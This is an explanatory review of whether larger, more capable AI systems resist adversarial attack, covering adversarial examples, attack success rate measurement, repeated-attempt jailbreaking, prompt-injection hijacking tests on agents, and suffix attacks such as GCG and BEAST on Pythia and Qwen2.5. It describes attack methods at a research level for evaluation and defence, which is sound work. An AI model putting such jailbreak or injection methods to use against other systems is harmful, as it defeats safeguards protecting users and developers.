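# Does greater capability make AI systems harder to fool? The expectation and its record in language models and superhuman Go programs

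## What does it mean for an AI system to be hard to fool?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system performs on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, recounts that some of the early work, around 2004, concerned spam filters. The field now also covers image classifiers, game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Many people in machine learning and AI safety expected systems to become harder to fool in this way as they became larger and more capable. Testing that expectation requires specifying what counts as fooling a system, how much effort the attacker is allowed, and in which of several ways the system became larger or more capable.

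### Average cases and worst cases

Researchers usually grade a machine-learning system by counting its mistakes on a test set, which is data held back during training. This measures average-case performance, or how well the system does on ordinary inputs that nobody picked to cause trouble. Capability means average-case skill at tasks, measured by benchmarks or playing strength.

A test set is close to useless for measuring robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost always look the same as one that never fails. But an attacker searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random, and if the search is good enough to find one, their rarity offers no protection.

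Average-case error is the mean of a loss L(f(x), y) over ordinary inputs x with correct answers y. Robust error takes, for each x, the largest loss over every input x′ that the attacker may put in its place, and averages those losses. A few hundred samples give a decent estimate of average-case error. Researchers usually can't compute the maximum in robust error, so they run the best attack they have and report the result. A better attack may do more damage, so published figures tend to overstate robustness.

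Carlini and colleagues call robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". This means that robustness and performance measure different things, though both could still rise together in practice.

People are also bad at guessing where a model will fail. According to an introductory brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a network trained on black-and-white photos of cats and dogs will probably cope with colour ones, but humans cannot always intuit which inputs will be unfamiliar to the model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values in a picture of a panda by an amount too small for a person to see, in whichever direction most increased the error of an image classifier called GoogLeNet, which then labelled the panda a gibbon. Inputs like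 this, which an attacker designs to cause a mistake, are called adversarial examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how invisible changes can do this by starting from a simple linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs changes by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The total shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large in an image with many pixels even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

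The gap between the two kinds of performance can be very large. On handwritten digits, a type of network with a test error of about 1% got 89.4% of adversarial digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were big enough to see, though people can still read such digits easily. Training on randomly perturbed digits barely helped. The two versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried still failed on 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits. Adversarial training, which trains a system on attacks so that it learns to resist them, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

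Systems other than neural networks can also be fooled. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that hand-written classification rules have the same problem and that camouflage works on people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) applies the idea to people who see an image only briefly.

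Language models and game-playing programs can each be fooled in their own ways. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection. An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that is trained to make one particular opponent blunder. Such a policy need not play well in general, and some that are otherwise weak have beaten superhuman programs at the board game Go.

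### What the attacker has to work with

A claim that a system is hard to fool is meaningless without a description of who is trying to fool it. Security researchers call this description a threat model. Carlini and colleagues describe it in terms of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may aim to cause any mistake at all or one specific mistake, which is harder. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know, distinguishing white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its internal parameters, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box attackers' knowledge is somewhere in between.

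An attacker's capabilities are the changes the attacker can make. Much of the early research gave the attacker an image and allowed only tiny edits to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to obey that rule and could not find a compelling one. Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture, since the viewers don't mind, and a spammer writes the whole message from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign would find it easier to knock the sign over than to alter it subtly. Jailbreakers are nearly unconstrained, because they can type whatever they like.

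How hard a system is to fool also depends heavily on how many tries, how much time and how much money the attacker has. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a system which attackers can only query from outside may be defensible in practice against people who get few queries or none. The same system might be easy to fool for someone with a copy of its parameters and a couple of days to work.

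It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them, which Gilmer and colleagues describe as a significant advantage. In practice, the defender usually releases a system and the attacker can then study it. This is why researchers insist on adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. Attacks tuned against older defences are a poor substitute, because a new defence can stop all of them and still have a weakness of its own.

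Defences that pass their inventors' own tests often fail against later attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen of the defences they examined, which came from leading machine-learning conferences. The inventors had already tried to test these defences adaptively, but not hard enough or not in the right way.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes prompt-injection tests in a simulated workplace on software agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest of those attacks worked in 11% of scenarios. Human testers then developed new attacks specifically for this model, and the best of these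 worked 81% of the time on tasks held back for the final test. Testing only the old attacks would have made the model seem much more secure than it was.

### Two meanings of attack success rate

Those percentages are attack success rates, the standard measure in the field. People regularly confuse two meanings of the term. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) defines it as the proportion of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published rates actually measure the share of goals the attacker achieves. A goal, or target, is typically one harmful request that the model should refuse, and the attacker may get many attempts at it.

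Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of ten targets, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The per-attempt rate is 1%. If the ten successes fall on ten different targets, the per-target rate is 100%. If they all fall on the same target, it is 10%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this flaw. It reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreak methods against the same Llama 2 model, and concluded that the first was more effective. But the first figure counted a target as broken if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second used only one response per target. A target with a 1% chance of being broken on each try has a 98% chance of being broken at least once in 392 tries, so the first method might be more effective, but these figures don't establish that.

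They also put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, asking each one 50 times and turning up the randomness of the responses. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, while the original study had reported 31% for single tries. A separate problem with the 83% figure is that some of the requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

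The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is often another language model. Judges make mistakes, and they may make different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) did not count a high success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear, which seems like the right policy.

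### What repeated attempts do

If a system fails on 1 input in 100, independently each time, the probability that it handles 100 inputs without failing is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. An attacker with 100 tries therefore has about a 63% chance of making it fail at least once.

If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, so that it fails on 1 input in 1,000, an attacker still has about a 63% chance of fooling it at least once in 1,000 tries. In general, the probability of at least one success in n independent tries, each with a success chance of p, is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−np), so the attacker's chance depends mainly on the product of n and p.

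This tenfold drop in the failure rate helps ordinary users a lot, since a mistake that used to turn up every week now turns up every ten weeks. But an attacker running a script only has to make ten times as many attempts. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, a 63% chance of at least one success now costs a dollar instead of ten cents. By comparison, each extra bit in a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it.

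The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently. When CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times on a set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the rate should have reached almost 100%. But some of the hijacks worked far more often than the average and others far less, and repeating an attack that almost never works does little to improve its chances.

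A made-up case shows how strong this effect is. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of fooling a target in one half of the group and a 0.1% chance in the other half. The average is about 5%, from which the formula predicts a success rate above 99% after 100 tries. The true figure is about 55%, because the attempts have fooled nearly all of the easy half but only about a tenth of the hard half.

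Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed this using jailbreak data on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that the model had not yet complied fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests changed much more slowly. The negative logarithm of the average success rate roughly followed a power law, a·n^(−b), meaning that it varied as a fixed power of the number of attempts, n. A small share of requests that were very hard to jailbreak produces this shape. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, had no such requests. Every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, and the model's average success rate climbed faster than any power law. The exact form of the curve is still in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the jailbreak data do not follow a clean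 power law.

Single-try success rates can even rank attacks in the wrong order. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on a single try had the higher success rate after 15 tries.

Assuming that tries are independent can also understate the danger, because a real attacker learns from failures. An attack that has worked once may well work again, so the effort of finding it is spread over every later use. However, a service can limit an attacker's tries. Vassilev and colleagues list query caps and bans on suspicious users among the available defences. These can make a deployed service harder to break without making the model inside it any harder to fool.

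### What can grow

"Bigger" and "more capable" cover at least six quantities.

- Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.
- Data is the amount of text, images or games that the system learns from.
- Training compute is the total calculation spent on training, which for language models grows roughly with model size multiplied by data.
- Inference compute is the calculation a finished system spends on one answer or move. A language model can use it to reason for longer. A Go program uses it to search further ahead, and Go programmers count the search steps per move as "visits".
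- Context length is how much text a language model can take in at once.
- Measured capability is average-case skill, as above. Unlike the other five it is a result, and developers can raise it with better training methods while the rest stay put.

These need not all affect robustness in the same way. A longer context gives a model more to work with, but it also lets an attacker write a longer prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking does this by filling the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Attackers can use inference compute too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the same kind of curve describes success over many tries, both for models solving mathematics problems and for attackers jailbreaking models.

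Companies rarely change only one of these at a time. A new commercial model is often larger than the last, with more training data, a longer context and different safety training. If it also has a lower attack success rate, we cannot tell from the comparison alone how much of the drop is due to size and how much to safety training.

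## Why did people expect more capable systems to be harder to fool?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published in March 2023 by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, opens by observing that the safety community had often assumed systems would become robust on their own as they grew more capable and more general. The essay does not name anyone who assumed this, and FAR.AI's researchers had reason to doubt it because they had recently beaten a superhuman Go program with an opponent trained to exploit it. This is therefore a critic's account of the belief, but it is still useful because it presents the argument for the belief fairly.

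If an invisible change to a picture makes a classifier call a panda a gibbon, the classifier must be relying on something in the picture that people don't use. Perhaps it does so only because it isn't very good yet. On this argument, a human-level system would have learned representations (internal descriptions of its input) at least as good as a human's, so it should be no easier to fool than a human.

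The argument's weak point is the phrase "as good as". Human-level performance normally means human-level accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a system might reach it with representations that are as useful as ours on average but quite unlike ours when someone tries to fool the system. The argument needs the representations to be similar to ours, or better in the worst case too, and a benchmark score doesn't establish either.

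Many successful attacks also look like plain incompetence. FAR.AI gives the example of KataGo, the Go program its researchers had beaten, which struggles with positions that require careful counting. One view is that today's systems only imitate intelligence, and that many of their weaknesses will go away once truly intelligent systems arrive. FAR.AI found this plausible at first sight but was deeply uncertain about it. The view is also hard to test, because if every successful attack is taken as proof that the system wasn't truly intelligent, no attack can count against it.

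Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley, came closer to stating this belief as his own. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he predicted that more powerful systems would probably learn features that humans also tend to use. A feature here is anything in the input that a network detects and uses. A network that only has to make predictions in a narrow range of situations can rely on features that people ignore, even if they are useless elsewhere. Shah expected training on a much broader range to favour features that work widely, such as objects, causes and three-dimensional space. He described part of this as raw intuition.

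But Shah was making a point about interpretability, which is how easily people can work out what a network is doing. He imagined researchers finding a neuron that detects whether one person in a dialogue is deceiving another. They would then know what the network represents, but not whether a carefully worded dialogue could fool the neuron. When an interviewer asked why systems wouldn't move beyond human features to some better set, Shah said he thought they eventually would. The interview supports the premise about representations, but it would be a stretch to cite it as a prediction that adversarial examples will disappear.

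People were also optimistic for a more general reason: scale had worked on so much else. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk for FAR.AI, Gleave (2024) pointed out that more computing power and data had solved some problems that more than a decade of research had not. Asked about the limits of alignment training, he said he thought that, with enough adversarial training, a model with the right representations should withstand attacks that add a string of odd text to a prompt. He was less hopeful about jailbreaks that resemble social engineering.

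### The evidence from image classifiers

Most of the early evidence came from image classifiers, which researchers had been attacking for years before people began jailbreaking chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and found that larger versions of a network tended to be more robust than smaller versions of the same design.

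*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) offered an explanation for why larger networks might be harder to fool. An ordinary classifier needs a boundary that puts each training image on the correct side, while a robust one must also put all the slightly altered versions of each image on the correct side, which can take a much more complicated boundary. Small networks may be unable to represent one. When Madry and colleagues adversarially trained very small networks on handwritten digits, some ended up assigning every image to the same class.

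They also compared two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. One network was ten times wider than the other, and they trained each with and without adversarial examples. The attack in the last column searches in many small steps for a damaging change.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
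| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Narrow | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, the extra width raised accuracy under attack by less than three percentage points, and the wide network still failed almost every time. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by more than 40 points at either width. It also lowered ordinary accuracy, but by less in the wide network (7.9 points) than in the narrow one (13.3 points).

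Greater depth also improved robustness. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) adversarially trained networks with up to 638 layers. Robustness kept improving substantially up to that depth, whereas ordinary image classification gains only marginally from layers beyond about 150. This suggested that networks that seemed large enough for ordinary classification were still too small for robust classification.

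Other researchers thought the bottleneck was data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed a simple mathematical model with two classes of inputs. Each input consists of d numbers, scattered at random around the centre of its class. For a suitable amount of scatter, one training example is enough to learn a classifier that does well on ordinary inputs. To learn one that also resists small changes to every number, the examples needed grow roughly as √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. Real photographs don't follow the model, so this isn't an estimate for them, but it shows how a system could have plenty of data to do well on ordinary inputs and far too little to be robust.

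If so, more data should help, and in two 2019 papers it did. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and beat the best previous accuracy under attack by more than five percentage points. FAR.AI notes that the extra images improved accuracy under attack more than ordinary accuracy. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika first trained a network on a large general dataset, a step called pretraining. They report that this raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 57.4%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 87%.

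These results made it reasonable to expect that scale would help, but most of them concern networks that were already getting adversarial training. Even Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika used adversarial examples in pretraining. There was good evidence that size, data and pretraining make a defence work better, but little evidence that they could replace one. The networks with ordinary training in the table are a fair sample of that limited evidence.

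### A theorem about size and smoothness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gave the belief some theoretical support. Its theorem concerns the smoothness of a function, measured by the Lipschitz constant, L. If an input moves by a distance δ, the output can move by at most Lδ, so when L is small, a tiny change to an image can't have a large effect on the result.

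Suppose a network with p parameters learns from n examples, each consisting of d numbers. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit the examples. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for a broad class of networks and data, any network that fits noisy training labels more closely than the noise warrants must have an L of at least about √(nd/p). Keeping L to a small constant therefore requires about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting the examples does.

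The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. About 60,000 parameters could fit it, but by this formula a smooth fit would take about 47 million. Real images have a lot of structure, so the effective value of d is probably much lower. The theorem could explain why networks that do well on test sets might still be fragile, since they may be large enough to fit the data but too small to fit it smoothly.

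The theorem gives only the minimum number of parameters a network needs to be smooth, though. A network with enough parameters may still be rough, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find a smooth one. Smoothness also protects only against small changes to an input, so it does little to stop jailbreakers, who can write whatever they like.

### Early evidence from language models

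Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the first large tests on language models, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The team paid crowdworkers to try to get harmful responses out of models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and collected almost 39,000 attacks.

Each model size came in four versions. The first was a plain language model, and the second had a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third generated several responses and returned the ones a separate model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to give responses that people prefer.

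Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The other three showed no clear trend with size. The version that filtered its responses was the hardest to attack at every size, though often because it gave evasive answers.

This closely resembles the pattern in the image results. Greater size helped the models trained to avoid harm but had no noticeable effect on the plain ones. RLHF plays a similar part here to adversarial training, though it isn't quite the same because most of its examples are not attacks. The attackers were crowdworkers typing by hand, so the result is little evidence of how the larger RLHF models would fare against specialists or automated attacks.

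### Reasons for doubt

The case from representations assumes that adversarial examples exploit mistakes, which better systems will stop making. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) disputed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that the patterns behind adversarial examples are real regularities that help a classifier predict the right label. People don't notice these patterns, and small changes to the pixels can reverse them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on their work, notes that an adversarial example made for one model often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. This is easier to explain if separately built systems learned the same useful pattern than if they happened to share the same bug.

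If Ilyas and colleagues are right, training for accuracy doesn't push a system to drop these patterns, and a more capable system may get better at finding them. Shah's argument suggests that broad training might remove them, because a pattern that helps separate ten classes of tiny photographs may be worthless across a broad enough range of tasks. So a lot depends on whether these patterns remain useful as training becomes broader, and results from a narrow dataset like CIFAR-10 can't settle that.

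Some researchers went further and claimed that accuracy and robustness trade off against each other. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which this tradeoff is unavoidable. One strong clue points to the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each nearly useless alone, are almost always right together. An attacker who can shift every clue slightly can barely affect the strong clue but can make all the weak ones point to the wrong label.

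A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs has to follow the weak clues in most cases where they contradict the strong one. The attacker can create that contradiction. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong clue is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most δ has an accuracy under attack of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%. A classifier that used only the strong clue would score 95% with or without the attack.

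FAR.AI found signs of the same trade-off in practice. DensePure, a leading defence from 2022, reached 84% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, a level undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI called this a "robustness tax" and inferred that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially likely to be vulnerable, since developers who don't work on robustness can put everything into capability.

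It is unclear how much the trade-off matters. The theorem shows that some problems force a choice, but people recognise photographs very accurately even after small pixel changes, so ordinary vision probably isn't one of those problems. In the experiments of Madry and colleagues, training for robustness also reduced accuracy less in wider networks. FAR.AI itself says that capabilities often do improve robustness, and it suggests that developers could one day "overshoot" on capability and then give up some of the surplus to gain robustness.

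The image results also mostly cover one type of attack. FAR.AI cites work showing that making a system resist one type, such as small pixel changes, can make it harder to resist another, such as small rotations. Even against pixel changes, progress had been modest. DensePure could guarantee 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet against very small changes, but only 54.6% when the changes could be three times as large, though still invisible to people. That is lower than the 62% that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, scored on ordinary images.

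*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) challenged this expectation most directly for language models. It gives two reasons why safety training fails, and neither is a lack of capability.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes one cause of failure as competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction that otherwise looks harmless. Making the model larger doesn't remove this conflict, because it comes from what developers train the model to do.

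The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns many skills from its general training data, but its safety training covers a much narrower range of situations. An attacker can look for requests that the model can follow but that its safety training never covered. GPT-4, for example, could follow requests written in a simple text encoding. The older, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from that attack because it couldn't reliably read the encoding.

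Wei and colleagues tested their ideas on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. At least one of their attacks worked for each of 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' red teaming. They concluded that scaling alone wouldn't fix the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Under their argument, safety training could keep up if developers extended it as fast as they extend everything else. But the argument also implies that some attacks will work better on more capable models, which is the reverse of the original expectation. Gleave made a similar prediction about jailbreaks that get a model to play a character, reasoning that more capable models pick up more spurious correlations from their data.

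### Five versions of the expectation

People who expected more capable systems to be harder to fool could have meant at least five different things. A result that refutes one of them may not count against the others.

1. Capability alone is enough. Attacks become less successful as a system gets better at ordinary tasks, even if nobody trains it to resist them. The cleanest test compares models of different sizes from one family, with no defensive training and equal effort by the attacker. If the larger models fail as often as the smaller ones, this version is wrong as a claim about the trend. A more cautious form says that robustness will appear only in systems that are both general and at human level. FAR.AI left that possibility open. Only a system that has reached that level could refute it, so anyone who holds it should say in advance what would count.

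2. Superhuman skill in a narrow domain is enough. FAR.AI's researchers chose to attack Go programs because they expected them to be unusually hard to exploit. One player's gain in Go is the other's loss, so coping with a hostile opponent is the whole point of the design. To refute this version, it is enough to find a superhuman program that regularly loses to an opponent with no great skill at the game. Finding the same weakness in several separately built programs would show that it wasn't one program's quirk.

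3. Scale makes defensive training work. This version concedes that a large model with no defences may be easy to fool, and predicts that a large model will get more out of adversarial training than a small one. It would fail if extra size brought no extra benefit, or if the benefit disappeared whenever attackers tried something that wasn't in the training. The image evidence favours it, and *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) reports clear scaling trends in language models that had adversarial training and little improvement in those that hadn't.

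4. Attack costs rise faster than attackers' means. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain serious flaws, as FAR.AI observes, but finding one is beyond most attackers. AI systems could become secure in the same practical sense without ever becoming impossible to fool. Evidence against this version would be attack costs that stay flat or fall as models improve, or that rise more slowly than attackers' budgets. The reward for a successful attack matters as well. Gleave notes that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, and he thought these two effects roughly cancelled out.

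5. Longer reasoning brings robustness. A Go program that searches further ahead can catch errors in its first impression of a position, and with unlimited search it would play perfectly. FAR.AI therefore expected search to make programs harder to exploit. A language model that reasons for longer might likewise notice that a request is a trick. The test is to give one model more inference compute while attackers adapt to it. If they succeed just as often, this version fails. It would also be in trouble if the extra reasoning helped only up to a point that attackers could easily get past, since no real system has unlimited time.

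### What forecasters expected

Few people put numbers on any of this, but FAR.AI did. It gave a 20% probability to researchers solving robustness before the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), 45% to their solving it afterwards, and 35% to their never solving it. FAR.AI presents these as subjective estimates.

The definition of "solved" is deliberately undemanding and requires only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. Many jailbreaks could still work, as long as none led to catastrophe. FAR.AI would accept AI systems that attackers could permanently trick into handing over 10% more resources in a trade. It would also accept attackers temporarily diverting most of a system's resources, as long as the damage wasn't permanent and the attackers eventually ran out of ways to exploit the system.

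The 20% covers two routes, gradual progress alongside capabilities and a sudden algorithmic insight. Because the insight could come without any help from scale, the 20% is not the probability that capability brings robustness. The 45% rests partly on money, since far more of the economy would depend on vulnerable systems, and partly on AI doing some of the research. FAR.AI compares this with cryptography, where codebreakers kept breaking ciphers for decades until designers produced ones that have withstood years of scrutiny. The 35% reflects the possibility that better AI helps attackers as much as defenders. Overall, FAR.AI thought robustness was more likely than not to arrive eventually, but doubted that it would arrive in time.

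In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of Wei's co-authors on the jailbreak study, organised a set of forecasts that were easier to score. He commissioned predictions of the best performance on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Three measured capability: competition mathematics (MATH), exams in many subjects (MMLU) and video recognition. The fourth measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The forecasters competed for prizes on a platform called Hypermind. These were the results for the first year.

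| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress fell short of the forecast only on the robustness benchmark. The shortfall of 3.8 points was within the range the forecasters had thought possible, and one year on one image benchmark is weak evidence. The contrast with mathematics is more striking, because progress there beat the forecast by almost 38 points. In a follow-up a year later, Steinhardt scored only the forecasts for mathematics and exams.

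Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 did keep rising. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74%, when the best ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. From measurements of how robustness grew with model size and data under adversarial training, they projected that it would rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and they judged it impractical to get far beyond 74% by scale alone. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label was no longer right.

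## Are bigger language models harder to fool?

The image experiments mostly compared networks that differed mainly in size. The nearest equivalent for language models is to compare models within a family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in almost the same way. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) was the first large public study of robustness within such families. Nearly all of the team worked at FAR.AI, and *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* describes an early stage of the same project.

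### The models, tasks and attacks

Most of the results come from Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All ten learned from the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so they differ almost only in size. Pythia models are weak by today's standards, so Howe and colleagues repeated much of the work on Qwen2.5, a more capable family from Alibaba, using models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The effect of size is harder to isolate in Qwen2.5 because Alibaba hasn't released the training data, and the team estimates that the smallest model learned from 18 trillion tokens and the others from 10.5 trillion.

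People can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, which makes it hard to say when an attack has worked. The team avoided most of this problem by turning the models into classifiers that choose between two labels. They trained each classifier on 20,000 ordinary examples of one of six tasks:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive or negative?
- Helpful: in which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful?
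- Harmless: in which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: which of these two words is longer?

A seventh test, StrongREJECT, put harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and GPT-4o judged whether they had complied.

All three attacks add meaningless text to the end of the input. RandomToken tries sets of ten random tokens until one works or the budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a white-box attack, starts from ten arbitrary tokens, uses the model's gradients to find promising single-token swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. BEAST, a black-box attack, builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most damaging candidates at each step.

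The attack success rate is the share of a model's initially correct classifications that become wrong after the attack. Leaving out the examples it already got wrong helps stop a bad classifier from looking easy to fool just because it is bad at the task, but doesn't remove the problem completely. On Helpful, the smallest and largest Pythia models were both only about 61% accurate, when guessing would give 50%, so many of their correct answers may have been close calls that a weak attack could reverse.

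### Size without defensive training

Whether larger models were harder to fool depended on the task. On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on Spam, the attack did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no visible difference.

Results for Qwen2.5 were similar. The larger models resisted attacks somewhat better on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and Helpful showed no obvious trend. Size mattered less overall than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower.

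Chance also had a large effect. The FAR.AI team took copies of Pythia models from the last 3% of pretraining and turned each into a classifier. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reports that robustness varied so much between copies of the same model that the differences could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes of a tenfold increase. The team suggests that training can end in many different solutions that work equally well on ordinary inputs, but only some of them also hold up under attack. A model's size seems to have little effect on which kind it ends up with.

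Larger models still tended to be more robust on average. In a talk on an earlier version of the work, Gleave, one of the team, said that attack success on a task like Spam fell from around 90% to 10%, but only with a thousandfold increase in model size, which he called "really quite inefficient". He summarized the results without defensive training by saying "it's a mess". These results count against the idea that capability alone is enough to make models robust, since a developer who doubles a model's size can't count on any improvement.

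The exception was StrongREJECT, where each larger chat version of Qwen2.5 was harder to jailbreak than the one below it. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models, unlike the classifiers, had already been through safety training. That would fit Anthropic's red-teaming study, where only the models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. However, the success rate counts only requests that a model refused before the attack, so each model faced a different set of requests. The smallest chat model had refused only 56% of the harmful requests, and only the three largest had refused more than 90%.

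### What attackers gain from more compute

Extra compute was much more dependable for attackers than extra size was for defenders. Let ρ be the attack success rate and κ the compute the attacker spends. The odds of success are ρ/(1 − ρ), and Howe and colleagues found that they roughly follow a power law:

ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

The exponent a describes how quickly the attack's odds of success rise with compute, and b sets the starting point. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles the odds, so a success rate of 1% becomes about 2%, and a success rate of 50% becomes 67%. When the attack already works nearly every time, quadrupling the compute roughly halves the number of failures. The formula sets no ceiling below 100%, but it only describes the range that the team tested.

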